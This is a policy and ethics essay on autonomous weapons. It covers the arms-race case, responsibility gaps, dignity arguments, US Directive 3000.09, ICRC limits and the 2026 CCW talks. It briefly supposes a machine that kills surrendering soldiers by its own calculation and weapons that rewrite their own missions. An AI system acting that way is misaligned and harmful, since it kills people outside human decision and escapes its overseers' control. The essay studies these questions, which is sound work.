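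Budgets and production targets show what governments expect to be useful, and the V2U is good evidence that Russia will use weapons that select their own targets. But the arms-race argument also requires evidence that removing human approval gives an army a significant advantage beyond what it gains from cheap drones, good links and terminal guidance. The best test would compare drones that finish an approved attack by themselves with similar drones that also choose their targets. No results from such a comparison are public, and Russia had the V2U when it failed to match Ukraine's strikes on supply lines.

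An enemy that removes people from strike decisions early also suffers from the software's mistakes. If its drones often attack decoys or its own troops, copying its approach would be a disadvantage. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece predicts that an army that keeps full human control will lose to an enemy operating at machine speed, but it acknowledges that there is not yet evidence for trusting most of these systems. Bondar and Mande more practically propose experimenting in American exercises. An army can do that, and learn to defend itself against autonomous weapons, while still requiring human approval for strikes in war.

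Some military powers keep stricter limits. France maintains that a human must remain in the decision-making loop, according to Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'* (2026), an AFP report. This shows that not every strong army must abandon human approval, but France, unlike Ukraine, is not fighting for its survival. Ukraine has begun testing weapons that choose their own targets.

Large swarms could eventually make the argument much stronger. If one operator sent 100 drones against 100 targets and they all arrived within two minutes, the operator would have 1.2 seconds to approve each strike. In March 2025, CSIS described swarming as limited to small experiments, and the reported attack that May involved only seven V2Us. To have more time for each decision, an operator could send the drones in waves or choose the targets from reconnaissance pictures before launch. Both methods would give the enemy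 more time to react, but no one will know how much that matters until armies have tried them against real defences.

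## Reasons for human decision that do not depend on reliability

Many objections to autonomous weapons rest on machines' mistakes and would weaken as machines improved. But even if an army had a drone that killed fewer civilians than its soldiers would in the same conditions, many people would still want a person to decide whom it attacks. Their reasons concern responsibility, dignity and the value judgments that any attack involves.

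### Arkin's better soldier

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that such machines are possible. His 2010 paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* gives six reasons. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure. Its sensors could be better than human senses, and it feels no fear or anger. It need not share the human habit of fitting new information to existing expectations, which Arkin partly blames for the Vincennes shooting. It can combine more information faster than people can, and a robot working beside soldiers could report their crimes.

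Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes mainly from a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and Marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated civilians, either by needlessly damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone. About 17 per cent thought troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. These answers are disturbing, but they don't show how often troops kill wrongfully, which is the rate a robot would have to beat.

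Arkin is also cautious about timing. His 2013 essay *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* describes his laboratory's work as "baby-steps" tested in simulation, and supports the moratorium proposed that year by Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings. But Arkin writes that there might be a moral imperative to use robots if they eventually protect civilians better than soldiers do.

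Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, applies a similar test to each combat situation. An army may use an autonomous weapon if the weapon would comply with the law of war at least as well as soldiers would, and the state that wants to use it must show this. Heller thinks weapons might pass the test fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities.

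Greater accuracy would not stop a government from sending robots to kill civilians, which is a weakness in Arkin's argument. Arkin lists reasons why people kill civilians in war, such as ethnic hatred, revenge and the belief that it will help them win, and points out that this thinking is alien to AI. But the government that sends the robots can still think this way. Soldiers have a duty to refuse a manifestly unlawful order, and some do, but a drone that hits exactly what its users choose would carry out a massacre efficiently. Arkin wants robots that obey the law of war, but acknowledges that armies may be reluctant to let them refuse orders.

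### The responsibility gap

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias's 2004 paper on machines that learn, *The responsibility gap*. One of its examples is a vehicle on Mars that learns which ground is easy to cross and then falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that caused the fall. The programmers wrote a sound program, but the vehicle acted on experience it had gained on Mars. Matthias argues that blame requires control, and that nobody had enough control over the vehicle to be blamed for the fall.

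Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied this problem to war. Sparrow, a philosopher, imagines an intelligent aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would cost too much. The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
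2. People can justly answer only for what they could control.
3. Programmers do not control a machine that learns and chooses for itself, and they may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets.
4. The commander who sends the machine does not control its choices either.
5. The machine cannot answer for them, because nobody can punish something that does not suffer.
6. An army therefore may not use such a machine.

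Sparrow argues that respect for enemy soldiers requires someone to take responsibility for killing them. If nobody does, "we treat our enemy like vermin", and their families never learn who decided on the killing or why. Responsibility also has a practical purpose, because courts can't deter war crimes if they have nobody to try. Sparrow compares the machine to a child soldier, who is too young to take the blame but can choose whom to shoot, so the officer is not fully in control.

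Sparrow's argument concerns machines with something like beliefs and desires of their own, so it covers fewer weapons than its conclusion may suggest. Sparrow concedes that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were more like artillery, where the officer who orders the shot accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. The detection network in a V2U is also like artillery. Nobody can predict each of its errors, but an army can estimate how often they happen, and the network has no aims of its own. An AI agent that chooses its own steps towards a goal is closer to the machines Sparrow describes.

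### Commanders, states and manufacturers

Lawyers usually dispute the fourth premise. Schmitt (2013), a scholar of the law of war, argues that a person can be responsible for an attack without controlling each engagement. Someone who programs a weapon to commit war crimes is responsible for them. An operator is also responsible for releasing a weapon that can't tell civilians from fighters in a place where the two are mixed, as is a commander who orders either act or knowingly lets it happen. On this view, commanders are responsible for the decision to deploy, which they control.

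The reply works well when the deployment was reckless, but less well when a commander had good test results and good reason to think that civilians had left, and the drone still killed a farmer. That commander may have done nothing wrong. Heller answers that the law also excuses a soldier who honestly mistakes a car for a tank, so the gap matters only if autonomous weapons make it larger.

*Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) objects that the existing accountability gap is not inevitable. Many people contribute to a strike, and afterwards each can blame someone else's estimate or intelligence. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) notes that the United States called its 2015 strike on an Afghan medical facility a "tragic incident" and its 2021 strike that killed ten civilians a "tragic mistake".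 Software gives everyone involved in a strike one more thing to blame. Heller's comparison with soldiers is fair, but if armies already excuse too many deaths, matching their record is a low standard.

A state can be held responsible even when no individual can. Article 91 of the First Additional Protocol makes each state in a war responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and liable to pay compensation for violations. Victims don't have to prove that a particular officer meant to break the law. State responsibility therefore covers much of the harm for which no individual can be held responsible, but a mistaken strike is not always a violation. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics of autonomous weapons misunderstand the rule on distinction. A careful attack that was neither aimed at civilians nor indiscriminate may not break the rule,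 even if it goes wrong. Victims also rarely find a court that will hear a claim against a foreign state.

Matthias illustrates the manufacturer's responsibility with a candle. If it burns down a house during normal use, the user is to blame, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. An arms company that hides a known fault is like the maker of the exploding candle. If the company discloses the fault, most of the responsibility passes to the army that uses the weapon anyway. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants companies to be liable for the weapons they build (*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, 2026). Liability would give them a strong reason to test their weapons and disclose what they find, but it would do little about an army that uses a well-documented weapon in the wrong place.

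### A drone sent against a category

The operators of the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia "selected a target category, not a victim", as Castellanos-Jankiewicz puts it, and never saw the people sheltering by the wall.

Under Article 30 of the International Criminal Court's statute, a conviction normally requires intent and knowledge. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. Bo (2022) explains in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* that this covers an operator who is virtually certain that civilians will die, but not a reckless one, who sees a risk and goes ahead anyway. Nothing published suggests that the Russian operators meant to kill those three people or were virtually certain that the drone would hit that building. A prosecution for the deaths alone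 would therefore probably fail.

A prosecution for attacking the gas station might succeed. If the station was a civilian object and the operators knew this, they intended an attack that the statute treats as a war crime whether or not anyone died. The fact that software picked out the propane tanks would not help them. If the station supplied the Ukrainian army, it may have been a lawful target, and a prosecutor would have to show that the operators knew the harm to civilians would be clearly excessive.

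The gap is wider when the category is plainly military. Suppose a commander sends drones against army trucks on a road, and one launch in 200 kills civilians. Over 1,000 launches, the commander should expect about five such incidents, and the chance of at least one is more than 99 per cent. But criminal liability depends on the particular attack, and the chance that any single launch will kill civilians is far from virtual certainty. A more accurate drone would kill fewer civilians, but each wrongful death would be even harder to foresee and therefore to prosecute.

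Other legal routes have problems too. Lawyers have interpreted the First Additional Protocol's standard of "wilful" attack to include recklessness, so a court applying it could convict a commander who ignored a known risk. But Bo found in earlier research, summarised in the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, that people working with autonomous weapons would often not meet even lower standards of intent. Commanders also answer for their subordinates' crimes, but according to Rethinking SLIC, a research project on liability for international crimes, this requires an underlying crime, and a machine can't form the intent to commit one.

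The law may give armies an incentive to give up control. In many countries, an operator who watches a drone turn towards a bus and fails to stop it could be guilty of a crime by omission. (Scholars disagree about whether the ICC's statute allows liability for omissions.) But the duty to act depends on being able to act, so an operator with no link to the drone can't commit this crime. Courts could remove that incentive by judging the launch more strictly when nobody will be able to intervene. They have not yet had the chance, since Bo knew of no prosecutions for war crimes committed with autonomous weapons or AI targeting systems.

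### Dignity and mercy

Heyns and the philosopher Peter Asaro argue that a machine should not decide to kill a person, even when the law would allow a soldier to kill that person. On this view, respect for human life requires that whoever takes a life understand what killing means and be able to choose otherwise. A machine lacks this understanding, so it treats its victim as an object that matched a pattern. Schwarz and Renic, in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), also object that machines "lack a conception of the value of life". The argument applies only to killing people, so it is not an objection to guns that shoot down missiles.

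Critics reply that war is already impersonal. An artillery crew fires at coordinates twenty kilometres away and never sees the people it kills. Arkin describes the bombing of Afghanistan and Iraq by crews in Nevada as "numbed killing". *Drones and Robots*, a survey of the ethics of unmanned weapons, finds drone campaigns much more humane than the great battles of the past. If shelling a trench does not violate the dignity of the soldiers in it, it is unclear why attacking them with an autonomous drone would.

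A commander who sends autonomous drones into a particular trench makes just as specific a decision as an officer who orders it shelled, so the officer's decision does not distinguish shelling from using drones. The objection to autonomous drones is more convincing when they may search a whole district for anyone who fits a profile, because then no person has considered the people who die, even as a group.

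Another answer is to accept that some older weapons are wrong for the same reason. Sparrow says this of anti-personnel mines, whose users leave it to chance who dies. This position is consistent, but anyone who extends it to artillery is objecting to most modern warfare. Sparrow's later paper, *Robots and respect*, defends the idea that autonomous weapons fail to respect an enemy's humanity. That argument is weaker if the robot is only a tool, because then the person who launched it does the killing.

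Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser make the related argument that a machine can't act for the right reasons, even when it does the right thing. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both this argument and Sparrow's argument about responsibility, and concludes that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle.

Dignity is a weak ground for an absolute ban if more civilians would die because of the ban. If soldiers would kill ten civilians while taking a village and machines would kill five, the ban would lead to five more deaths. People who accept the dignity argument can still give it some weight, especially where machines would save few lives or none.

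Mercy is a more practical concern. A soldier can spare someone whom the law allows him to kill. Heller doubts that this makes war more humane, because sparing lawful targets has unintended consequences and people who feel compassion also feel worse emotions. But mercy could affect how many people die. Arkin cites American interviews from the Second World War which indicated that only 15 per cent of the men had fired at the enemy during an engagement, though 80 per cent had the opportunity. Historians have since questioned those figures. If soldiers do often hold their fire, machines that never hesitate could kill fewer civilians but lawfully kill many more enemy soldiers. They might also end the war sooner.

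### Evidence and values

Heller argues that the law of war mostly follows a "machine logic", because it sorts people and objects into categories by what an observer can see. For example, a soldier who raises his hands is surrendering, whatever he wants. Heller accepts that some cases need human judgment, such as two boys playing with toy guns. Bo thinks that distinction and proportionality always require a judgment about context. Their dispute is partly about facts that better sensors and software could establish, and partly about values.

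| Question about a strike on a tank | What could show that the answer was wrong |
|---|---|
| Is it a tank? | The wreck |
| How many people are in the house next door? | A count |
| How much would destroying it help? | Partly, the later course of the battle |
| How many civilian deaths would that justify? | No observation |

Even the confidence threshold for an attack depends on a value judgement. Suppose a commander considers killing a civilian nine times as bad as letting a fighter escape. Attacking then makes sense only if the chance that the target is a fighter exceeds 9/(9 + 1), or 90 per cent. If killing a civilian is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99 per cent. Testing can check the accuracy of the software's probabilities, but not whether 9 or 99 is the right number. Schmitt writes that the law allows more doubt in the middle of a battle than in a quiet area.

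Proportionality combines both kinds of question. Schmitt thinks software could estimate civilian harm about as well as the US military's current method, which already relies heavily on algorithms. Military advantage is harder to assess because it depends on the situation. A strike that would hit a command post and kill five civilians brings a greater advantage early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat.

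Human Rights Watch concluded that no programmer could reproduce the human judgment needed to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Schmitt proposes leaving that judgment to people, who would set a cautious limit on civilian harm for each kind of target and adjust it as the war changed. Software could raise the limit under rules they had approved, for example if it found a group of tanks instead of one.

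That is a reasonable division of work, but the limit can go out of date. If the enemy's army collapses an hour after launch, a drone without a link will still apply the old limit. The scheme also shows that people can make a value judgment before an attack and leave a machine to apply it. Tim McFarland, a legal scholar quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, sees nothing in humanitarian law that necessarily rules out some reliance on machines.

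### If the machine never made a mistake

If a machine never misidentified a target and never missed, it would cause no deaths by mistake, so the argument about such deaths would not apply and the confidence threshold would no longer matter. Someone would still have to answer for the lawful deaths, but the commander could do that by taking responsibility for deploying the machine. A machine that only made fewer errors than soldiers would still cause some deaths by mistake for which perhaps no individual could fairly be blamed.

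Proportionality would still matter if weapons were perfectly accurate, because a correctly identified tank may have a family living next to it. A government could also give a perfectly accurate weapon an unlawful target. Both concerns are good reasons for people to set a weapon's targets and limits, and to be able to change them, but neither requires a person to approve every strike. The arguments from dignity and mercy would also apply to perfectly accurate weapons, and they come closest to requiring that approval. The dignity argument depends on a moral premise that many people reject, and the mercy argument depends on how often soldiers spare people they could lawfully kill.

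## Legal and policy standards for human control

An army could meet either of the two leading standards for human control with a weapon that picks its own targets, because neither requires a person to approve each strike. American military policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Many states and campaigners want international law to require "meaningful human control", which means that people must understand, limit and answer for each attack. The American standard mostly leaves officials and commanders to decide when such a weapon is acceptable, while supporters of meaningful human control usually want some limits that no official could waive.

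### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09 does not define "appropriate" levels of human judgment. The omission is deliberate, according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute, West Point's centre for the law of war. American diplomats argue that the right level depends on the weapon, the mission and the function within the weapon. A system that shoots down drones during a heavy attack, for example, may need less human input than a loitering munition in a city.

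The directive sets out how the Pentagon may approve autonomous weapons. It doesn't ban any kind of weapon, although Lawfare describes a widespread belief, even inside the Pentagon, that it does. It also doesn't require a human in the loop, so people can exercise their judgment earlier, when they approve the weapon and decide where to launch it.

The binding parts of U.S. Department of Defense policy concern design, testing and approval. Controls must be easy for trained operators to understand and must clearly show which actions the operator must perform and which the weapon will perform. Tests must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts. Testers must also look for unanticipated behaviour, and after the weapon enters service the military must watch for changes that require new tests.

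Most new autonomous weapons need two approvals, each from three senior officials. Before formal development, the Pentagon's heads of policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify that the design allows for appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before the weapon enters service, the heads of policy and acquisition and the vice chairman check the test results, the training and a final legal review.

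Outsiders can't tell how strict these reviews are. Lawfare cites a report for Congress which found that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through one. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has disclosed little about how it has applied the directive since then. The department may have refused dangerous weapons, approved everything or received very few requests.

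Four groups of weapons are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, as long as they have no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and ships;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

Autonomous weapons that are exempt from senior approval may select only equipment as targets. A weapon that selects people needs that approval, which senior officials are free to give. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review, and the Pentagon must document why each one qualifies for the exemption.

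The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define "urgent" or set a time limit. The waiver does not cover the testing and legal requirements, which are in other parts of the directive. It lets the Pentagon field a new weapon quickly in a war, when pressure to accept weak test results would be greatest.

The directive requires an ability to end engagements only for weapons in the operator-supervised class. The Lieber Institute's article overstates this by saying the policy requires that operators be able to intervene and override the weapon when necessary. The department's AI principles, which also apply, call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that behave in unintended ways. But the Pentagon could argue that a drone with no radio link meets this requirement if it can shut itself down.

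Human Rights Watch called the US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks. However, its engineering and management rules are more detailed than those in most treaty proposals. Its main weakness is that the department writes the rules, judges its own compliance and can change the rules at any time.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

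President Trump ordered an update to the directive on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days, until September 3, to complete it, and required a review every year after that to keep up with AI. The memorandum does not specify any change to the standard of human judgment.

Its general policy could make the revision either looser or stricter. The policy directs national-security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, which could mean fewer reviews or shorter tests. But it also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". If the Pentagon applied that definition strictly to each weapon in flight, a drone without a radio link would be harder to approve than it is now.

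Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Defense Secretary Hegseth that a rapid update could endanger American troops and their allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risk if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Just Security argued in July for clearer definitions rather than entirely new ones.

No revised directive appears to be public as of early December, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished a new version without announcing it. The 2023 text therefore remains the best guide to American policy.

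### The Senate's draft

Congress could make parts of the policy harder to change by putting them into law. On June 10 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds specific requirements. Operators must be able to supervise the weapon, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control through a fail-safe mechanism. The weapon must also give operators enough data to monitor it and must record how it selected its targets.

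The supervision requirement would be a large change. Read literally, it would rule out weapons that nobody can contact after launch, which the 2023 directive allows. Its effect would depend largely on the final wording, because lawyers might argue that choosing the search area and setting a timer counts as supervision.

The draft would also write the directive's senior reviews into law and create a database of failures and near misses. It would ban the use of autonomy and AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. The Pentagon's test office would have to check that weapons work against realistic opponents, although the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

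The framework largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the draft. In July it was still a committee text. To become law, it would have to pass the full Senate, go through negotiations with the House of Representatives and be signed by the president, and provisions often change or disappear before then.

### Meaningful human control

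Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The group is named after the article of the First Additional Protocol that requires states to review the legality of new weapons. It wanted governments to discuss what people must do in an attack instead of arguing about how intelligent a machine must be to count as autonomous. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude empty forms of control, such as pressing a fire button whenever a computer prompts it.

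The phrase "meaningful human control" attracted wide support partly because it was vague. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to make it more precise with two conditions they called tracking and tracing.

*Tracking* means the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. Suppose a commander wants to destroy an army truck but would call off the attack if the truck were carrying wounded soldiers. The system tracks that reason if it would also call off the attack then. The condition concerns what would happen if the facts were different, so one successful strike can't show that an army has met it.

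*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands its capabilities and possible effects, and knows that others can rightly hold them responsible. A commander who launches a drone without knowing that it often confuses buses with rocket launchers does not meet this condition. If no one else meets it either, nobody has meaningful control.

Both conditions apply to the people and the machine together. A guided missile cannot detect what is in a truck, but the crew may have checked beforehand and may still be watching. Approval of each strike is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for control. An officer who approves a name in 20 seconds without understanding how the software chose it may lack meaningful control. A ship's crew may have meaningful control without approving each shot if they switch on an automatic gun only when no friendly aircraft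 are near.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions for meaningful human control are useful for finding weaknesses, but a court would struggle to apply them because they don't settle how many reasons a system must track, or how reliably. Some failures must be acceptable, since no human army responds correctly to every relevant fact, but the conditions don't specify how many. Treaty proposals usually replace the general idea with limits that are easier to check.

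### The Red Cross's limits

The most influential of these proposals comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). In 2021 it recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of an attack, and the situations in which armies may use them, for example only where civilians are absent. It also recommended that a person be able to supervise the weapons and switch them off.

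The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes treaty language for two of these ideas. One provision would ban weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and any weapon whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to wounded and surrendering soldiers. It also worries that police forces would use them, and that armed groups would acquire or modify them.

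The other provision would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. A civilian bus can be a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but not after they get off. Software that recognises the bus can't determine whether soldiers are on board. A tank's status doesn't depend on its current use, so a weapon that searches for tanks is less likely to destroy something that has become civilian.

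The ban on targeting people fits the evidence well, since no public test shows that software can reliably recognise surrender. However, it would also forbid weapons in the rare places where no one could be surrendering or wounded, and it would remain in force if software improved. The restriction on objects is easier to defend because it would give up relatively little, since the weapons that work best already search for radars, missiles or armoured vehicles. An army would still need a person to choose a pickup truck as a target.

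### The UN experts' text

States have discussed human control of autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols limit or ban particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts worked on "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument should be binding.

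The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft from that December, contains the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon if people can't anticipate and limit its effects as the law of war requires. It recommends several ways to keep control:

- a human assessment of the legal obligations, under a responsible chain of command;
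- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- no significant changes to the mission by the weapon itself, including through learning during the mission;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" a mechanism that makes it destroy or disable itself.

None of this requires a radio link or approval of each strike. Because the draft uses "and/or", a drone that nobody can recall could qualify if it disarms itself when its time runs out. The draft also uses "should" for these measures, which is weaker than the "shall" of a treaty. Still, it is more specific than the American standard about what a commander has to limit. Its rule against weapons that rewrite their own missions would matter a great deal if an AI agent ever directed the weapons.

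The chair had also moved the requirement for judgement and control from the part on existing law to the part on these weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. This avoided asking states to agree that current law already requires human control, which the United States denies.

The chair made more concessions during the last session. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the September 3 meeting, records that he deleted a paragraph on manufacturing and other matters. Some states objected to "shall" because it implied a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Switzerland called the new version a minimum basis and a "possible landing zone", while France pointed out that the text was not a treaty and said it could accept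 it. The paragraphs on the human role were so contentious that the chair moved them to an informal meeting that evening.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the report "significantly watered down". The report kept its references to control and human judgment, but Türkiye said for the record that it did not regard them as a new legal standard or as a demand for constant direct control, according to another United Nations transcript. States therefore adopted the wording without agreeing on what it requires.

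### Why states disagree

The United States gives three main reasons for opposing a new standard. It argues that existing law already requires human judgment about distinction, proportionality and precautions, that fixed rules would put it at a disadvantage against enemies who ignore them, and that commanders, operators and designers remain accountable under the present system. In March 2026 its delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

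The second reason is a fair objection to requiring an operator to approve every shot, which would endanger a ship under missile attack. It is a weaker objection to the UN draft, because "context-appropriate" is almost as flexible as "appropriate". The more important disagreements are about the word "control", which implies that a person can affect what the weapon does, and about whether any standard should be legally binding. "Good faith" and "care" describe the person's attitude, so a commander could satisfy both without knowing what a drone will hit.

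Even the Lieber Institute's article, which is sympathetic to American flexibility, warns that the standard could become "more formal than substantive" without stronger safeguards. It cites Israel's reported use of Lavender as an example of how human oversight can break down when there are many targets.

Russia likewise argues that existing law is sufficient. According to JURIST, it also says the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Russia has an interest in avoiding new limits, since it already uses the V2U and tests other autonomous drones on Ukrainian cities.

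China has supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons since 2018, but it defines them very narrowly. In a paper to the UN group that year, it described them as weapons that are lethal, involve no human intervention at any stage, can't be stopped, kill indiscriminately and can learn to exceed their users' expectations. China argued that such weapons would make it easier to start wars and could not distinguish soldiers from civilians. But if a weapon must have all five features to be banned, any weapon with an off switch would fall outside the ban. China could therefore support its own proposal and keep developing almost any weapon now in use.

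American and Chinese leaders discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. In its account, quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", but did not include the commitment on military decisions. In 2024, by contrast, the two governments publicly affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

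The new understanding, if real, is a welcome sign that both governments see a shared danger. But "involved" is a looser standard than "control", because an officer who chooses a drone's search area is already involved in what it attacks. Neither government has explained what the understanding would require it to stop doing.

Ukraine officially bars weapons that choose and attack people on their own, but during its war with Russia it has been testing drones that select their own targets. Ukraine is short of soldiers and faces Russian jamming, so it would find it hard to accept a treaty against such weapons while Russia remained free to use them.

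The United Kingdom has traditionally argued that existing law is enough, but accepts that weapons need "context-appropriate human involvement". Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* criticises Britain for staying silent in September 2025 when 42 states declared the draft ready for negotiation. A year later the British delegate praised the chair's revised text as clearer and more concise, but stressed that it had to be legally and operationally sound. Britain is now closer to its European allies on the wording than on whether a treaty is needed.

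Supporters of a treaty respond that governments wrote the existing laws of war for human decisions. In a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, the chair of the UN group summarised one of their concerns as gaps in accountability, because the law places duties on states and people, not machines. A treaty could make it much easier to establish who was responsible by requiring records, limits and a named commander, although it could not make a machine responsible.

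This position has wide support. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted over 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the UN group's text. In November it counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The November criterion was easier to meet, so the higher total does not show that support grew.

### The November conference

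The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on November 16, 2026. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol. The most detailed public account is Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold writes for Lex International and supports a treaty, so he judges events as an advocate, but his record of how the text changed is specific.

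Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the operative parts in square brackets to mark them as disputed. Overnight on Friday, supporters of a treaty agreed to replace "protocol" with "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Both were removed by 3:30, and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

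The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to write the instrument. States will then decide whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Russia and the United States already had a veto over binding rules, although Løvold argues that the outcome gives them one. They would have kept it if the conference had agreed to "negotiate", because any protocol would still have needed consensus. Treaty supporters lost a commitment that the result would be law, which would have made a later refusal more embarrassing. They also gained a little, because the group must now produce an instrument, whereas its earlier task was to formulate elements of one. Even so, two more years of talks could easily end with a document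 that permits everything the group's most reluctant member wants to do.

States could instead negotiate outside the CCW, as they did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. A willing majority could then agree on strict rules quickly. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty, and several of Russia's neighbours decided to leave it in 2025 because they feared an attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons might still discourage manufacturers and influence armies outside it, but it would not bind the countries furthest ahead in developing them.

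### One drone under both standards

Suppose an army sends a drone that has no radio link into a marked square, 5 kilometres on each side. It has 20 minutes to attack the first tank it recognises. If it finds none, it disarms itself and crashes. Reliable scouts report that every civilian and friendly soldier has left.

Under the American directive, the drone is an autonomous weapon because the operator has chosen only a class of target. It needs both senior approvals unless the deputy secretary waives them. The drone has limits on time and area, and the officials could approve it if it performed well in tests. The commander would exercise judgment by choosing the square and checking the scouts' reports.

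The UN draft of December 2025 also covers the drone, because it expressly includes weapons whose operator has set the parameters of the target. It would allow this attack too, because the type of target, the time, the area and the number of attacks are all limited, and the drone disables itself. The ICRC's additions would not change this result, since a tank is a military objective by nature.

The answers differ once the commander changes the order. The table is for a weapon that has passed its tests. "Allowed" means that the standard itself would not prevent the attack, but the ordinary law of war still applies in every case.

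| Order to the drone | US directive | UN draft, December 2025 | UN draft with the ICRC's additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack a tank in the empty square | Allowed after senior approval | Allowed | Allowed |
| Attack a truck on a road with civilian traffic | Depends on how officials judge the risk to non-targets | Prohibited if people can't anticipate and limit the effects | Also prohibited if the target profile includes civilian trucks |
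| Attack anyone carrying a weapon in the square | Allowed after senior approval | Allowed if people can anticipate and limit the effects | Prohibited |

In the truck example, the three standards differ less than they appear to. Where nearly all the vehicles are civilian, about half of even a good detector's alarms may be false. A commander who knew this could not lawfully launch the drone under any of the three texts, because the attack would break the existing rule of distinction. The UN draft would mainly add pressure to find out the error rate before launch. The American directive also requires tests, but it lets the Pentagon decide how many errors are acceptable and keep that number secret.

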